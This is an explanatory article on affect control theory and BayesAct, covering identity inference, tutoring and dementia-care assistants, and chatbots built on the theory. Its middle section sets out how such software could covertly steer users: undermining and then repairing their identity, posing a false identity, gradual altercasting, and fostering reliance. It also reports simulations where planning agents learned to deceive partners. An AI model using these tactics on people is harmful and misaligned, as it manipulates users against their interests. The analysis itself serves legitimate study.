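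Heise himself had come across the problem in a 1987 study with Neil MacKinnon, which Kelly describes. Deflection explained 61 per cent of the variation in likelihood ratings when the actor clearly belonged to one institution, but only 24 per cent when the actor didn't. In 2010 they published an extension of the theory that sorts identities into institutions by analysing their dictionary definitions. *Event Likelihood Judgments Revisited* (2021) found that deflection still strongly predicts likelihood with Heise's newer equations, and that the two diverge most often for events that don't clearly belong to one institution. People's ratings also depended on how normal and common an event seemed and on whether they had experienced anything like it.

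Vague identities matter most for a chatbot that tries to confirm how someone sees themselves. "Friend" and "failure" aren't tied to one institution as "surgeon" is, so deflection may predict less accurately what people expect of someone with those identities.

### Predicting one person

Most of these tests measure how well the theory predicts a group. Kelly asked which act most people would find appropriate, so that respondents would draw on their knowledge of the culture rather than their own habits. The 61 per cent in Heise and MacKinnon's study likewise refers to judgments about events, and doesn't mean the theory can predict 61 per cent of what somebody does.

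The correlations in Kwang and Swann's review give a better idea of what can be predicted about an individual. Suppose equal numbers of people have positive and negative self-views, and a favourable and an unfavourable evaluator are equally popular overall. With a confirmation effect of 0.25, about 62 per cent of people with positive self-views would choose the favourable evaluator, compared with 38 per cent of people with negative self-views. Guessing each person's choice from their self-view would therefore be right about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The effect of 0.50 in Robinson and Smith-Lovin's second experiment would raise this to 75 per cent, but that experiment's effect was measured in 78 students.

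Feelings are no easier to predict. Whether feedback is favourable explains about 8 per cent of the variation in how people feel afterwards, and whether it confirms their self-view explains less than 2 per cent. Affect control theory could in principle do better, since it also considers power, liveliness and the other person's identity. But the researchers in these studies measured each person's self-view directly, while a chatbot would usually have to infer it from the conversation.

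## How can software use the theory to read a user and choose its tone?

Hoey and colleagues first presented BayesAct in 2013 and published it in full in 2016. Unlike Interact, it doesn't need to be given the user's identity in advance. The program starts with a rough estimate of who the user takes themselves to be, revises that estimate each time the user does something, and uses it to choose a tone.

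### Deciding without seeing everything

BayesAct is a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions on incomplete information. A tutoring program, for example, can't see how skilled a student is. Skill is a hidden state, and the program sees only right and wrong answers, which are noisy observations because weak students sometimes guess correctly and strong ones slip. The program therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each level of skill. After every answer, it works out how the student's skill may have changed, then raises the probability of the levels that make the new answer likely. The designer also writes a reward, a formula that scores each outcome, and the program picks the action with the highest expected reward. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action.)

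In BayesAct, the hidden state also includes the identities of the program and the user. The program represents each identity as a probability distribution over EPA profiles, so it can treat a user as probably confident but possibly discouraged instead of averaging the two. It stores this belief as a few hundred samples, each a complete guess about both identities and the impressions so far.

Hoey and colleagues also split each of the program's actions into what it does, such as setting an exercise, and how it does it, such as by suggesting or commanding. They represent the manner as an EPA profile. Designers can make progress on the task depend on deflection, so that the model predicts a student will learn more slowly when the tutor's manner feels wrong.

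### The formulas

BayesAct turns the affect control principle into a statement about probability. Its "deflection potential" is

φ(f′, τ′) ∝ exp(−(f′ − τ′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f′ − τ′))

where f′ is the list of nine sentiments after an event, τ′ is the list of nine impressions, and Σ is a table of weights that lets some sentiments matter more than others. With equal weights this is just e^(−D/α), where D is the deflection and α is a setting with a default of 1.

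At the default α, each extra point of deflection makes an act about 63 per cent less likely. When Kelly's respondents chose among acts, each extra point made them only about 5 per cent less likely to pick one. Matching their answers would require an α of about 20, though the comparison is rough because they chose from fixed lists. A program with the default setting may therefore predict people's next acts with too much confidence, and draw conclusions that are too strong when they do something else.

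A second rule keeps identities from changing too quickly:

probability of the new sentiments ∝ e^(−D/α − S)

S is the squared change in each identity since the last turn, divided by a setting for how much the designer expects that identity to drift. Suppose a student insults the tutor. Either an ordinary student has done something odd, which makes D large, or this person doesn't feel like an ordinary student, which makes S large. The program weighs the two explanations, whereas someone using Interact has to decide which label can change. The more drift the designer expects, the more readily the program revises identities instead of leaving the deflection in place.

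The reward has two parts:

R = Rₓ(a, x) − k·D

Rₓ scores the application's goal, given what the program does (a) and the state of the task (x), and k sets how heavily deflection counts against an action. If k is 1, the program will choose an action that adds two points of deflection when it gains more than two points on the goal. Hoey and colleagues left the best weighting for later research. *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit* (Hoey and MacKinnon, 2019) describes agents that shift the balance between emotional fit and goals according to how uncertain the situation is.

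### One turn with a tutor

Hoey and colleagues built a tutor that sets practice questions from the Graduate Record Examination, an American test for admission to postgraduate study. After answering a question, the student can click a button to make a remark, such as a complaint that the question was too hard. The program first needs an EPA profile for the remark. *Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, a shorter conference paper by Hoey, Schröder and Alhothali, treats this complaint as "whine", with a profile of -1.4, -0.8, -0.5.

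The program then compares the complaint with what each of its samples predicted. Suppose it has only two guesses, each with a probability of 50 per cent. If the student feels like an ordinary student, the equations predict an act with an evaluation of 1.5, and if the student feels like a failure, -0.5. (Both predictions are invented.) With the default amount of noise, an evaluation of -1.4 is about 45 times as likely under the second guess, so the probability of that guess rises to 98 per cent. In the real program each guess predicts a range of acts, so one complaint would change the belief less.

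To choose its reply, the program considers several deliveries close to the one the affect control principle predicts. For each, it predicts the next impressions and the student's progress, then picks the delivery with the highest expected reward. That delivery is again a profile, so the program uses the statement closest to it. In the conference paper's example, it apologises for having been too demanding. A separate rule sets the next exercise at the student's estimated level nine times out of ten and one level higher otherwise.

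This tutor plans only one turn ahead. A program that planned further ahead could also say something slightly out of place to learn from the student's reaction, even though this would briefly raise deflection.

Translating remarks into numbers is less reliable than the equations make it seem. Hoey and colleagues asked 37 people to match each remark to an act and to rate the remark directly. Participants matched the complaint to "whine", which the dictionary rates as weak (-0.8), but rated the complaint itself as fairly powerful (1.27). The same click could therefore make a student look powerless or forceful, depending on which ratings the tutor used, and the two papers give different accounts of which it used.

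### Finding an identity in simulation

When both identities are known and fixed, BayesAct reproduces Interact's predictions, so the evidence for the theory and the gaps in that evidence apply to BayesAct too. Hoey and colleagues tested whether it could also infer an unknown identity by having pairs of BayesAct programs interact. They gave each program its own identity, drawn at random from a dictionary, and set its initial estimate of the other's identity to average. The programs took turns for 50 steps, with random noise added to every act. Their estimates usually came close to the true identities within about 15 steps.

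Their guesses became less accurate as the noise increased. The researchers measured error as the squared distance between the guessed and true identities. By this measure, a professor and a student are 1.7 apart. With 100 samples and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average error was about 0.8. When the noise doubled, the error rose to about 2. Hoey and colleagues describe BayesAct as robust up to this level of noise, which seems too favorable because the error is larger than the distance between a professor and a student.

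They also tested partners who moved back and forth between two identities. The program followed slow changes well, but in one example with a faster change, its estimate lagged by about 30 steps. A student who became discouraged halfway through a lesson might finish the lesson before such a program registered the change.

The main limitation is that the simulated partners behaved exactly as BayesAct assumes people do. The simulations show that BayesAct can infer an identity from the actions of someone who follows the theory. Real people follow it only loosely, so their identities would be harder to infer.

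### Why match a user's identity?

Even a fixed tone isn't neutral, because any tone treats the user as some kind of person. A brisk order treats them as a subordinate, and a gentle reminder treats them as someone who needs looking after. Good teachers and carers adjust their manner to the person in front of them, and few people would consider that sinister. Affect control theory also suggests why adjusting a program's tone might help. Someone treated in a way that doesn't fit their identity will try to put the relationship right, which takes effort away from the task.

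The case for adapting tone to the user is stronger still for people with dementia, who may need a carer beside them even to wash their hands. The COACH, an automated assistant, monitors them at the sink and plays a recorded prompt when they get stuck. Lin, Czarnuch and colleagues, in *Affectively Aligned Cognitive Assistance Using Bayesian Affect Control Theory* (2014), report that it works well for some people but less well for others, and suspect that the recordings' fixed tone is a primary reason. One person may find a prompt bossy, while another prefers to be told plainly what to do. If the right tone leads someone to accept the prompts, they can do a private task without another person in the room.

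A form filled in when someone enters a care home may not be enough to choose the right tone for them. Lin and colleagues cite research showing that identity changes dramatically and becomes vaguer over the course of Alzheimer's disease, which is a reason to infer it from the person's current behavior. In *Qualitative study of affective identities in dementia patients*, König, Francis and colleagues investigated the identities of care-home residents with Alzheimer's so that designers could tailor prompts to each resident. In *Emotional Identity in Assistive Technology for Aging*, Hoey (2022) argues that designers who want people to adopt the technology should consider who users believe they are, as well as what they can do.

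### The tutor with real students

The tutor's only trial was a pilot with 20 people, mostly engineering undergraduates. Ten used the BayesAct tutor and ten used a version that chose its remarks at random. After about 20 minutes, they rated statements from 1 (not true) to 5 (true). Hoey (2014), in *Bayesact III*, a lecture, gives the average ratings, which include these:

| Statement | BayesAct tutor | Random tutor |
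|---|---|---|
| The dialogue was simple and natural | 3.50 | 2.00 |
| The tutor would improve my skills | 3.40 | 2.00 |
| I enjoyed using it | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| It seemed to know what kind of person I am | 2.90 | 2.11 |
| It seemed to understand my feelings | 2.80 | 2.00 |
| I am satisfied with it overall | 2.70 | 1.70 |

Four of the six differences were statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, although the result for understanding feelings depends on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The differences in enjoyment and in seeming to know the user were not significant.

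The random tutor was easy to outperform because it could respond to a wrong answer with remarks like "I wonder if you are just too stupid for this". A tutor that was always polite would have been a better comparison. The researchers asked students whether the tutor would improve their skills but didn't measure whether it did. They rightly urge caution because the sample was so small.

The pilot is an even weaker test of identity inference. The program initially assumed that every user was a typical student, and its settings allowed little change to that assumption. The pilot therefore mostly tested whether someone in a known role prefers fitting replies to random ones.

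### The handwashing assistant

For handwashing, Hoey and colleagues first simulated people with four different identities. They compared BayesAct with assistants that always delivered prompts the same way. The table gives the average number of steps to finish, with each run capped at about 50.

| Identity of the simulated person | BayesAct | Always "confer with" | Always "prompt" | Always "command" |
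|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 13.0 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 30.1 |
| Elder | 12.8 | 12.6 | 16.9 | 41.5 |
| Convalescent | 13.3 | 13.9 | 19.0 | 31.6 |
| Boss | 25.0 | 32.1 | 50.6 | 50.6 |

A commanding tone worked badly for everyone. But a single considerate tone, "confer with", did about as well as BayesAct for everyone except the person who felt like a boss. A designer could get most of the benefit by choosing one good tone, without inferring anyone's identity.

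The simulation also can't show that low deflection helps, because the researchers assumed it does. Their rules made a prompt with high deflection likely to confuse the person and one with low deflection likely to get them moving again, so the results only show what would follow if those rules were true.

Lin and colleagues then built a working prototype. A camera above the sink measured the distance between the user's hands as a sign of power and their speed as a sign of liveliness. A virtual carer on a screen gave each prompt in one of five styles, including "bossy", "motherly" and "bored", which 27 people had rated in an online survey.

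The researchers ran two tests with an actor, who moved more openly and quickly in the first. The assistant's prompts were slightly less powerful and rather livelier in that test, as the theory predicts for a more powerful and active user. According to the University of Waterloo's *ACT@HOME* project page, the actor in the demonstration videos was Luyuan Lin, the student who built the system. The actor's movements can't account for all of the difference in the prompts, because the researchers set the program's starting guess about the user to "elder" in the first test and "lonesome elder" in the second.

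The prototype had no way to measure evaluation, the dimension on which people agree most, but in the second test its estimate of how good the user felt rose from a starting value of -0.64 to an average of 1.13. The model's assumptions, together with the readings of power and liveliness, must have produced that rise. A program can therefore produce a confident estimate that a user feels good about themselves without any direct evidence. Lin and colleagues hypothesize that patients with Alzheimer's will benefit by following more prompts and completing more steps on their own.

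### The builder writes the goal

In the tutor, the application goal was Rₓ = −(x − 2)², where x was the student's estimated skill on a three-level scale, so the program scored highest when skill reached 2. BayesAct would infer identities and choose its tone with the same equations for any other goal, such as a shop's sales or the minutes people spend using a company's chatbot. Hoey's lecture lists both therapeutic and advertising agents as future applications.

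The builder also decides how heavily the program penalizes deflection and which identity to give it. One of the University of Waterloo videos shows the handwashing system as a "bossy assistant", with an evaluation of -0.89 instead of the usual 1.51. The penalty doesn't protect the user from these choices, because it measures whether an event fits the identities involved, not whether it is good for anyone. If a user feels like a failure and the builder has given the program a harsh identity, treating the user dismissively may incur very little penalty.

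## Could such software steer people instead of accommodating them?

A BayesAct program pursues whatever goal its builder rewards, and affect control theory suggests four ways it could pursue that goal by changing how a user feels. The program can confirm an identity the user already has. It can undermine that identity and then offer to restore it. It can present a false identity of its own, so that the user responds to a person who doesn't exist. Or it can treat the user as a different kind of person until they become one, which sociologists call altercasting.

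According to the theory, a user would notice deflection. Robinson and colleagues write that high-deflection events can seem unlikely, disturbing or even unreal, and may cause some stress. A method that keeps deflection low should therefore be harder to notice than one that raises it.

### Four ways to change how a student feels

Suppose a student called Ana has failed an exam and tells a chatbot about it. The numbers here are invented, and the example leaves out power and liveliness. Ana usually feels like a student, an identity with an evaluation of 1.5, but since the exam she has also begun to feel like a failure, an identity with an evaluation of -1.5. As before, the pleasantness of her emotion is twice the impression of her minus the sentiment for her identity.

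If the chatbot treats Ana as a capable student who had a bad day, she seems as good as students in general, and the formula gives a pleasant emotion of 1.5. If it agrees that she has never been any good at exams, it confirms her identity as a failure, and the formula gives -1.5. Neither reply should seem very odd to her, because each fits an identity she already half accepts. So when someone is torn between two identities, a chatbot can steer them by choosing which one to confirm. The gloomy reply raises deflection somewhat if the chatbot has been acting as a friend, because a harsh remark makes a friend seem less friendly.

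It takes a sharper remark to unsettle Ana. Suppose she still thinks of herself as a student when the chatbot mentions that most people pass this exam. If the impression of her drops to -0.5, her emotion falls to -2.5. The gap between that impression and her identity adds 4 points of deflection by itself, so she should feel it. Reassurance that restores the impression to 1.5 also restores her emotion to 1.5, the same level a kind reply would have produced. The formula has no term for relief or gratitude, so it doesn't predict that Ana will feel better for having been unsettled first. The builder benefits from the moment in between, when Ana wants to restore her standing and might, for example, buy a revision course.

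The repair may also be incomplete. Hoey and Schröder give an example in *Bayesian Affect Control Theory of Self* in which deflection is 1.0 when a professor asks a student something, rises to 8.0 when the professor yells, and is still at least 4.0 after the professor listens or apologises. A chatbot can avoid this problem if something else has already upset the user, as the exam has upset Ana, because it then only has to offer the repair.

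A chatbot can present a false identity without raising deflection. Ana's most fitting response depends on who she thinks she is dealing with. If the chatbot comes across as a wise mentor, the theory predicts that she will defer to it whatever its builder's purpose, much as an employee agrees with a boss. Nothing will seem odd to her unless the chatbot acts out of character.

People can use displays of emotion to establish a false identity. Robinson and colleagues describe studies in which students read about criminal cases, and researchers varied the emotions that the offender or the victim showed. The students thought less badly of repentant offenders and gave them lighter sentences, as the theory predicts, because a good person would feel remorse after doing harm. The students judged written accounts, but a chatbot's sympathy is also written, and a program can produce it whether or not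 its builder cares about the user.

Altercasting changes Ana's own identity. If the chatbot treats her as someone who can't cope without guidance, the treatment doesn't fit a student and creates deflection. She can reduce it by resisting or by accepting the new identity. BayesAct weighs deflection against a penalty for changing identity, and for a single dimension with the impression held fixed, the best compromise is

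x = (f + βt) / (1 + β)

where x is her new evaluation, f is her old one, t is the impression that the chatbot's treatment creates, and β is how easily her identity drifts. If t is 0, Ana moves from 1.5 to 1.36 when β is 0.1, and to 0.75 when β is 1. The less sure she is of who she is, the further she moves.

Altercasting is much harder to notice in small steps because deflection is calculated by squaring each gap. Treating Ana as a failure all at once would create a gap of 3 and a deflection of 9. Ten steps of 0.3 would create a deflection of only 0.09 each, or 0.9 in total, provided she fully accepted each new identity before the next step.

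People may not notice deflection as reliably as the theory implies. Kelly's students judged some high-deflection events quite likely. Ana could also blame the exam for any unease the chatbot caused. Asking users how they feel may not settle the question. Ayduk argues in *Consistency over flattery* that research on feedback has relied too heavily on consciously reported feelings, and also looks at implicit and behavioural responses. A user might react to being treated as the wrong kind of person without being able to report it.

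### What a program finds when it has time to plan

Software can find these strategies without being programmed with them. In *Intelligent Affect*, Asghar and Hoey ran simulations in which BayesAct programs found deceptive strategies by planning ahead. They call the deception "manipulation" only when the deceived party keeps its own identity while responding to the deceiver's false one, and "altercasting" when the deceived party takes on a new identity to match the false one.

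Planning lets a program depart from the affect control principle. Hoey and colleagues point out that two parties who follow the principle and know each other's identities don't need to plan far ahead, because each can assume the other will act fittingly. But a party with time to spare can look for a better action. Asghar and Hoey give the example of a teacher who seems ruthless at the start of a course. This feels slightly awkward, but it establishes a relationship that helps the students pass.

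Their programs used Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations of an interaction and picks the next move with the best average result. The search considers acts close to the one that the affect control principle recommends. With little time, it tries only a few conventional acts and can't simulate very far ahead.

The researchers first tried the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either takes $1 or gives the other $10. In a single game, taking always earns a player more, but two players who give earn $10 each, while two who take earn $1 each. Each player's starting identity was 80 per cent friend and 20 per cent scrooge. The researchers treated giving as "collaborate with" (1.44, 1.11, 0.61) and taking as "abandon" (-2.28, -0.48, -0.84). Players tended to choose whichever move was closer in emotional meaning to the act that fit them best.

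| Player | Partner | Profile of most fitting act | Example | Closer move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Friend | 1.98, 1.09, 0.96 | treat | give |
| Friend | Scrooge | 0.46, 1.14, -0.27 | reform | give |
| Scrooge | Friend | -0.26, -0.81, -0.77 | look away from | take |
| Scrooge | Scrooge | -0.91, -0.80, -0.01 | chastise | take |

A friend gives and a scrooge takes, whether the other player is a friend or a scrooge. Someone who wanted the $10 would therefore gain more by making the other player feel like a friend than by posing as one.

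In the simulations, small differences in treatment could change a player's identity greatly. In one example, the partner gave and the player took this as collaborating, which is friendly but cooler than a friend would expect. After one game, the player's identity had an evaluation of -1.36 and was closest to "failure". In a similar example, where the player took giving as "flatter" (2.1, 1.45, 0.82), the player's identity had an evaluation of 2.77 after the first game and was closest to "date". These are individual runs, and the fall was so steep partly because each player's identity was already part "scrooge".

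Planning time made the most difference for players that discounted the future heavily. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its value, compared with about nine tenths for a factor of 0.99. Players with the lower factor cooperated when they had less than about 10 seconds to plan. With more time, one player started to defect after a few games, and it started sooner the more time it had. Both players then ended up defecting and earned less. Against a partner who always gave, a player that discounted heavily and had only a few seconds to plan began to take the money after about 12 games, while one with 120 seconds always began by the second game.

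Players with the higher discount factor mostly kept cooperating, because with extra time they found that defecting would leave them worse off in the long term. In a longer account of the experiments, *Monte-Carlo Planning for Socially Aligned Agents using Bayesian Affect Control Theory*, Asghar and Hoey (2015) add that even these players defected now and then when they had 60 seconds. Asghar and Hoey base each result on only 10 runs and warn against reading too much into small differences.

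Players with little time cooperated because they hadn't found the alternatives, not because they were rewarded for behaving well. Their reward depended only on the money. Some alternatives were close by. A friend's most fitting act towards a scrooge has a deflection of 4.6, and glaring at the scrooge has a deflection of 6.0, which is about where taking the money becomes as fitting as giving it. Restraint that depends on a program having too little time to search will weaken as computers get faster.

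Even so, a player with more time to plan rarely outwitted one with only one second. The player with less time soon noticed the defections and defected too, and both usually earned less than if they had cooperated.

### A weaker robot that takes the lead

Deception worked better in a game where two robots had to agree on where to go. They moved along a line and earned points only when they were close together. Each earned up to 100 points a step at its own favourite spot and 30 at the other's. Each robot had information only about its own favourite, so they exchanged EPA profiles as signals. Under a shared rule, the more powerful or livelier robot would lead.

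One robot had a weak, quiet profile of 2, -1, -1, and the other a strong, lively one of -2, 1, 1. If both signalled honestly, both would go to the stronger robot's spot. Asghar and Hoey counted a game as manipulation when the weaker robot got both of them to its own spot by making the stronger robot believe that the weaker one was more powerful or lively.

With equal resources, this happened in 80 of 1,000 games. When the researchers gave the weaker robot a better initial estimate of its partner's identity, the number rose to 150. They then also let it try more acts, including less conventional ones, and varied how long it could plan. The table gives the percentage of games in which the weaker robot misled its partner. In the simplified game, the conventional signal is the average of the two identities, while the full game uses affect control theory's equations.

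| Planning time (seconds) | Simplified game | Full game |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 31.5 | 26.4 |
| 60 | 36.8 | 31.6 |
| 120 | 38.6 | 34.6 |
| 360 | 45.0 | 37.8 |
| 600 | 47.5 | 41.2 |

Planning time made the difference because a false signal brings no benefit at first. The robots spent about half of each 40-step game settling who would lead, so the benefit showed up only in simulations that ran far enough ahead. A wider choice of acts didn't help the weaker robot when it had only two seconds to explore them. With 600 seconds, its average score in the simplified game was 1,222, compared with 425 at two seconds. Ten minutes would be too long for a conversation, but most of the gain came in the first 30 seconds, and the researchers hadn't optimised their program for speed.

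These percentages are weak evidence of how often a program could mislead a person. Both parties were simulated and used the same equations, so the deceiver could predict its partner far better than any program can predict a human. The stronger robot also had only two seconds to plan, and its planning didn't account for its partner having more. The robots' identities barely represented feelings, since a robot's evaluation showed which spot it preferred rather than how nice it was.

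The prisoner's dilemma results also suggest that a chatbot's tone may matter less than its actions. When Asghar and Hoey added noise to the signals showing how a player made a move, it usually made little difference, because the move itself was much stronger evidence of the player's identity. A chatbot that also books, buys or recommends things would reveal more about itself through its actions than one that only talks.

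### Do people accept the identities others give them?

The sociologists Eugene Weinstein and Paul Deutschberger introduced altercasting in 1963. They defined it as projecting onto other people an identity that suits one's own goals, and regarded it as a basic way of controlling others. In their small pilot study, students who received hostile responses tended to treat the attacker as better at the task and to hand over responsibility for it. This hints that unsettling people can make them defer, but the study examined how people cast others, not how they accept being cast.

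AURA Lab's research overview *Altercasting* describes two forms of the technique that the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis distinguished. A persuader can tell people who they are ("you, as a responsible parent"), or can take on a role that draws out a matching one, as when a salesperson plays the novice so that the customer acts as the expert. BayesAct's false identities work in the second way.

According to the overview, direct tests are scarce and their results are mixed. In the largest test, Turner, Banas and colleagues left out about 2,400 seemingly lost letters with handwritten messages to whoever found them. Some messages made a direct request, and others cast the finder in a role. Casting people in a good role didn't raise the number of letters returned, but casting them in a bad one lowered it. However, a note from a stranger is a weak form of altercasting because its writer knows nothing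 about the reader and can't adjust to their response.

Conversations can have more effect. Swann's *Identity Negotiation* describes experiments in which people whom others had labelled hostile became more aggressive, and people thought to be extraverted became more sociable. But some of them fiercely resisted. In 1982, Swann and Hill had someone tell participants that they seemed dominant or submissive. Those who disagreed went out of their way to prove the label wrong. For example, people who saw themselves as dominant became especially dominant after being called submissive.

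Whether people accept someone else's mistaken view of them seems to depend on how certain each side is. In a 1984 study, Swann and Ely had interviewers question extraverts they believed were introverts, or the reverse. The interviewers' questions encouraged people to describe themselves wrongly. People who were unsure of their self-view tended to go along with this if the interviewer was very sure, while those who were certain resisted and eventually changed the interviewer's mind.

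This fits BayesAct's drift setting. Similarly, Asghar and Hoey's robots coordinated better when they began without a firm identity, because one of them quickly settled into the less powerful role. A confident chatbot would therefore have the most influence over people like Ana, whose view of themselves has just been shaken. But Swann and Ely measured people's answers to questions about extraversion in one interview, so their study doesn't show that anyone's identity changed permanently.

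### Changing feelings by changing identities

Support groups offer evidence about longer and more emotional contact. Francis (1997), in *Ideology and interpersonal emotion management*, studied a divorce group and a bereavement group. Francis found that the groups had different ideologies and explained the loss of a spouse differently, and that each group's leaders gave members new identities to fit its outlook. The same technique could serve another outlook, including one that suited a company. But people join a support group hoping it will change how they feel, and they can see who is leading it.

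New labels may not be enough to change how people see themselves. *Compassion In Action*, a 2026 conference paper, uses interviews and transcripts to study recovery after divorce and bereavement. It concludes that participants' new identities felt authentic because they had first done something compassionate or taken some control of their lives. When others stigmatised them or told them what to do, they experienced deflection and withdrew emotionally. If this is right, a chatbot that told Ana she was resilient would have less effect than one that got her to do something resilient, such as booking a resit. The evidence is qualitative, so it can't show how large the effect was.

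### Would people keep coming back?

A chatbot can steer someone over a long period only if they keep using it. An extension of affect control theory by Neil MacKinnon and Heise helps predict when they would. In this theory, each person has a fairly stable feeling about who they are overall, called a self-sentiment. The identities they take on from day to day add up to a more temporary feeling about themselves. The gap between the two is called inauthenticity, and people look for situations and companions that will close it.

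Hoey and Schröder (2015) turned the theory into a computer model. In its simplest form, the temporary feeling is a running average in which older interactions gradually lose weight:

new feeling = 0.8 × old feeling + 0.2 × latest identity

The 0.8 is a setting from one of their examples. Suppose Ana's self-sentiment is 1.5 and she has five conversations in which she feels like a failure. Her temporary feeling falls to about -0.5. Conversations in which she felt like an ordinary student would bring her back towards 1.5 but never all the way. If a flattering chatbot made her feel like someone with an evaluation of 2.5, she would be back at 1.5 after five conversations. Further conversations with it would push her above her self-sentiment, and she should start to prefer someone less flattering.

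The theory therefore predicts that people will rely on a confirming chatbot as long as something else keeps undermining them. It doesn't predict that the reliance will grow by itself. A builder who wanted to keep Ana as a user would do better if she kept feeling inauthentic elsewhere, or if the chatbot itself sometimes unsettled her. Constant praise should make someone with a negative self-sentiment feel inauthentic and drive them away.

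Hoey and Schröder's own simulation gives another reason to expect people to move on to someone else. They prefer a version of the model that keeps a person's identities separate, since a woman who is an executive at work and a partner at home may not want to be treated as a blend of the two in either place. Their simulated woman felt partly like a daughter and partly like an employer. After 20 turns with her mother, she felt mostly like a daughter, and the model predicted that she would next choose an employee. After 20 turns with the employee, it predicted that she would choose her mother, and each time it ranked the person she had just been with as the worst choice.

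A person whose chatbot confirmed only one side of them should therefore look elsewhere for confirmation of the others. But a chatbot, unlike a mother or an employee, can change roles from one conversation to the next. If it inferred which side of a user had been neglected and took a role that confirmed it, it could, in principle, be the user's best choice of conversation partner every time.

Prolonged use could also change the self-sentiment. Hoey and Schröder's model allows this, although they switched it off in the simulation. If each conversation replaced 1 per cent of a person's self-sentiment with their current feeling about themselves, and that feeling stayed constant, about 63 per cent of the original would be gone after 100 conversations. The 1 per cent rate is invented, and nobody has measured the real one. Hoey and Schröder also say that experiments with people are needed to decide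 between the two versions of their model.

The nearest evidence about people is Swann and Pelham's study of college roommates. Students were more likely to plan to change roommates when the roommate didn't see them as they saw themselves. Students with negative self-views were just as keen to leave a roommate who thought too highly of them as students with positive self-views were to leave one who thought too little of them. Swann adds that once people have settled into a relationship that confirms their self-view, commitments and inertia tend to keep them there. This supports the idea that users could form a lasting attachment to a chatbot that confirms how they see themselves, but not to one that flatters everyone.

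## Can language models supply the theory's measurements, and has a chatbot been built on it?

In BayesAct's pilot with students, users replied by clicking on ready-made remarks. A chatbot has to handle whatever people type, so it must turn sentences into EPA profiles and profiles back into sentences. Two research groups have built chatbots on affect control theory that do both, but neither has reported a test in which users talked to its system.

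### A chatbot from 2020

Asghar and colleagues wanted a large collection of sentences with EPA ratings, but compiling one was too expensive, so they used DeepMoji, a neural network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which of 64 emojis would go with a text. Two people gave each emoji an EPA profile. The program then calculated a sentence's EPA profile by averaging the 64 emoji profiles, giving more weight to the more likely emojis. According to Heise's figures for words, ratings from two people have a reliability of only about 0.4 for potency and activity.

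"I hate you" came out as -1.63, 0.85, 0.49, which is close to "malign" and "injure". "I quit" came out as almost neutral (-0.1, 0.89, 0.17), and the nearest acts were "search" and "smirk at". Three judges rated 73.9 per cent of the profiles for 100 lines of film dialogue as good.

The theory then supplied a profile for the reply, based on identities the researchers had chosen. Between friends, "I hate you" has a deflection of 17.09, and the recommended reply is close to "care for". Between enemies, the deflection is 2.21, and the recommended reply is close to "bellow at".

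The chatbot was weakest at writing replies. The researchers trained two kinds of neural network on about 200,000 exchanges from films, and gave each a prompt and a target profile. The judges found that only 23.1 per cent of one network's replies, and 27.6 per cent of the other's, suited both. About half of the replies suited the prompt and about half suited the profile, so about a quarter would have suited both by chance if the two were unrelated. One network, playing a friend, answered "I hate you" with "you must be tired now".

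The judges also rated how emotionally suitable the complete system's replies were, from 0 to 2. A network that didn't use the theory scored 0.41, and the versions that did scored between 0.39 and 0.59. Only the highest score, for a pair of enemies, was significantly better than 0.41.

Asghar and colleagues point out that people would find the task hard too. Their example is a reply to "I failed my exam" with a target of 1.97, 1.71, 1.51. It isn't obvious what someone could say to Ana, the student in the earlier example, that would match those levels of kindness, power and liveliness exactly. Many sentences might work, and people would disagree about the profile of each one.

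### A life coach that uses ChatGPT

Modern language models write fluently, which solves the worst of these problems. *Advancing Affective Intelligence in Virtual Agents Using Affect Control Theory* (Lithoxoidou, Eleftherakis and colleagues, 2025) describes AvataRena, an animated life coach whose words come from ChatGPT. AvataRena also processes messages with DeepMoji, but keeps only the most likely emoji. Heise's program Interact finds the act closest to that emoji's profile and calculates the most fitting response. The system then translates the response's profile into an instruction about tone. For example, a profile of 3, 3, 3 tells ChatGPT to reply in a "positive, empowering and energetic manner".

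The researchers ran the system on 1,480 questions from Counsel Chat, a database of mental-health questions with therapists' answers, and compared its replies with ChatGPT's replies without the instruction about tone. Average deflection was 14.76 with the instruction and 24.07 without it, a difference of 0.862 standard deviations, large by the usual conventions. The instruction also made the replies more varied. Without it, 84 per cent counted as "applaud" or "cheer", which seem poor ways to answer people who are depressed or worried about a relationship. With it, 30 per cent did.

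However, the researchers scored the system on the quantity it was designed to minimise. The system prompted ChatGPT to use a particular tone, and the researchers measured how close the reply came to that tone. The comparison replies had no instruction about tone. The result shows that ChatGPT can follow such an instruction, but not that anyone would feel better or trust the coach more, because no users took part. A fixed instruction to be gentle would have been a tougher comparison, since a single considerate tone did almost as well as BayesAct in most of the handwashing simulations.

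The score also looks unreliable. One person asked about a boyfriend of three weeks who was taking antidepressants and wanted time to think. Both replies advised giving him space and supporting him, but one had a deflection of 2.56 and the other 26.2. The most obvious difference is that the reply with the lower score opened with a word of sympathy. Keeping only the most likely emoji probably exaggerates such differences in score, because a small change in wording can change which emoji is most likely.

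Lithoxoidou and colleagues may also have made a mistake with the scale. Five people rated the emojis from 0 to 5, whereas the theory's scale runs from -4.3 to +4.3, with 0 as neutral. The paper describes no conversion, and its example suggests there wasn't one. It gives the broken-heart emoji a profile of 0.43, 1.33, 0.72. These numbers mean very bad, rather weak and very quiet on a scale from 0 to 5, as one would expect, but slightly good, fairly powerful and slightly lively on the theory's scale. Interact matched them to the act "grasp" and recommended "cheer" in response. A simple conversion would have given -3.6, -2.0, -3.1.

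If the researchers did skip this step, no message could register as bad, however desperate it was. The error would affect both sets of replies, so it wouldn't explain the whole difference between them, but the coach's target tone would often have been wrong.

The deflection scores aren't comparable with others in this field either. Lithoxoidou and colleagues measured the gap between the reply and the ideal act using three numbers, while Heise's formula compares nine sentiments with nine impressions. Lithoxoidou's team calls its result a distance, but two profiles on the theory's scale can be at most about 15 apart, so the average of 24.07 must be of squared distances.

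They also assume that lower deflection goes with more positive emotions, but affect control theory doesn't predict this. A coach that minimised deflection for someone who feels like a failure might make them feel worse.

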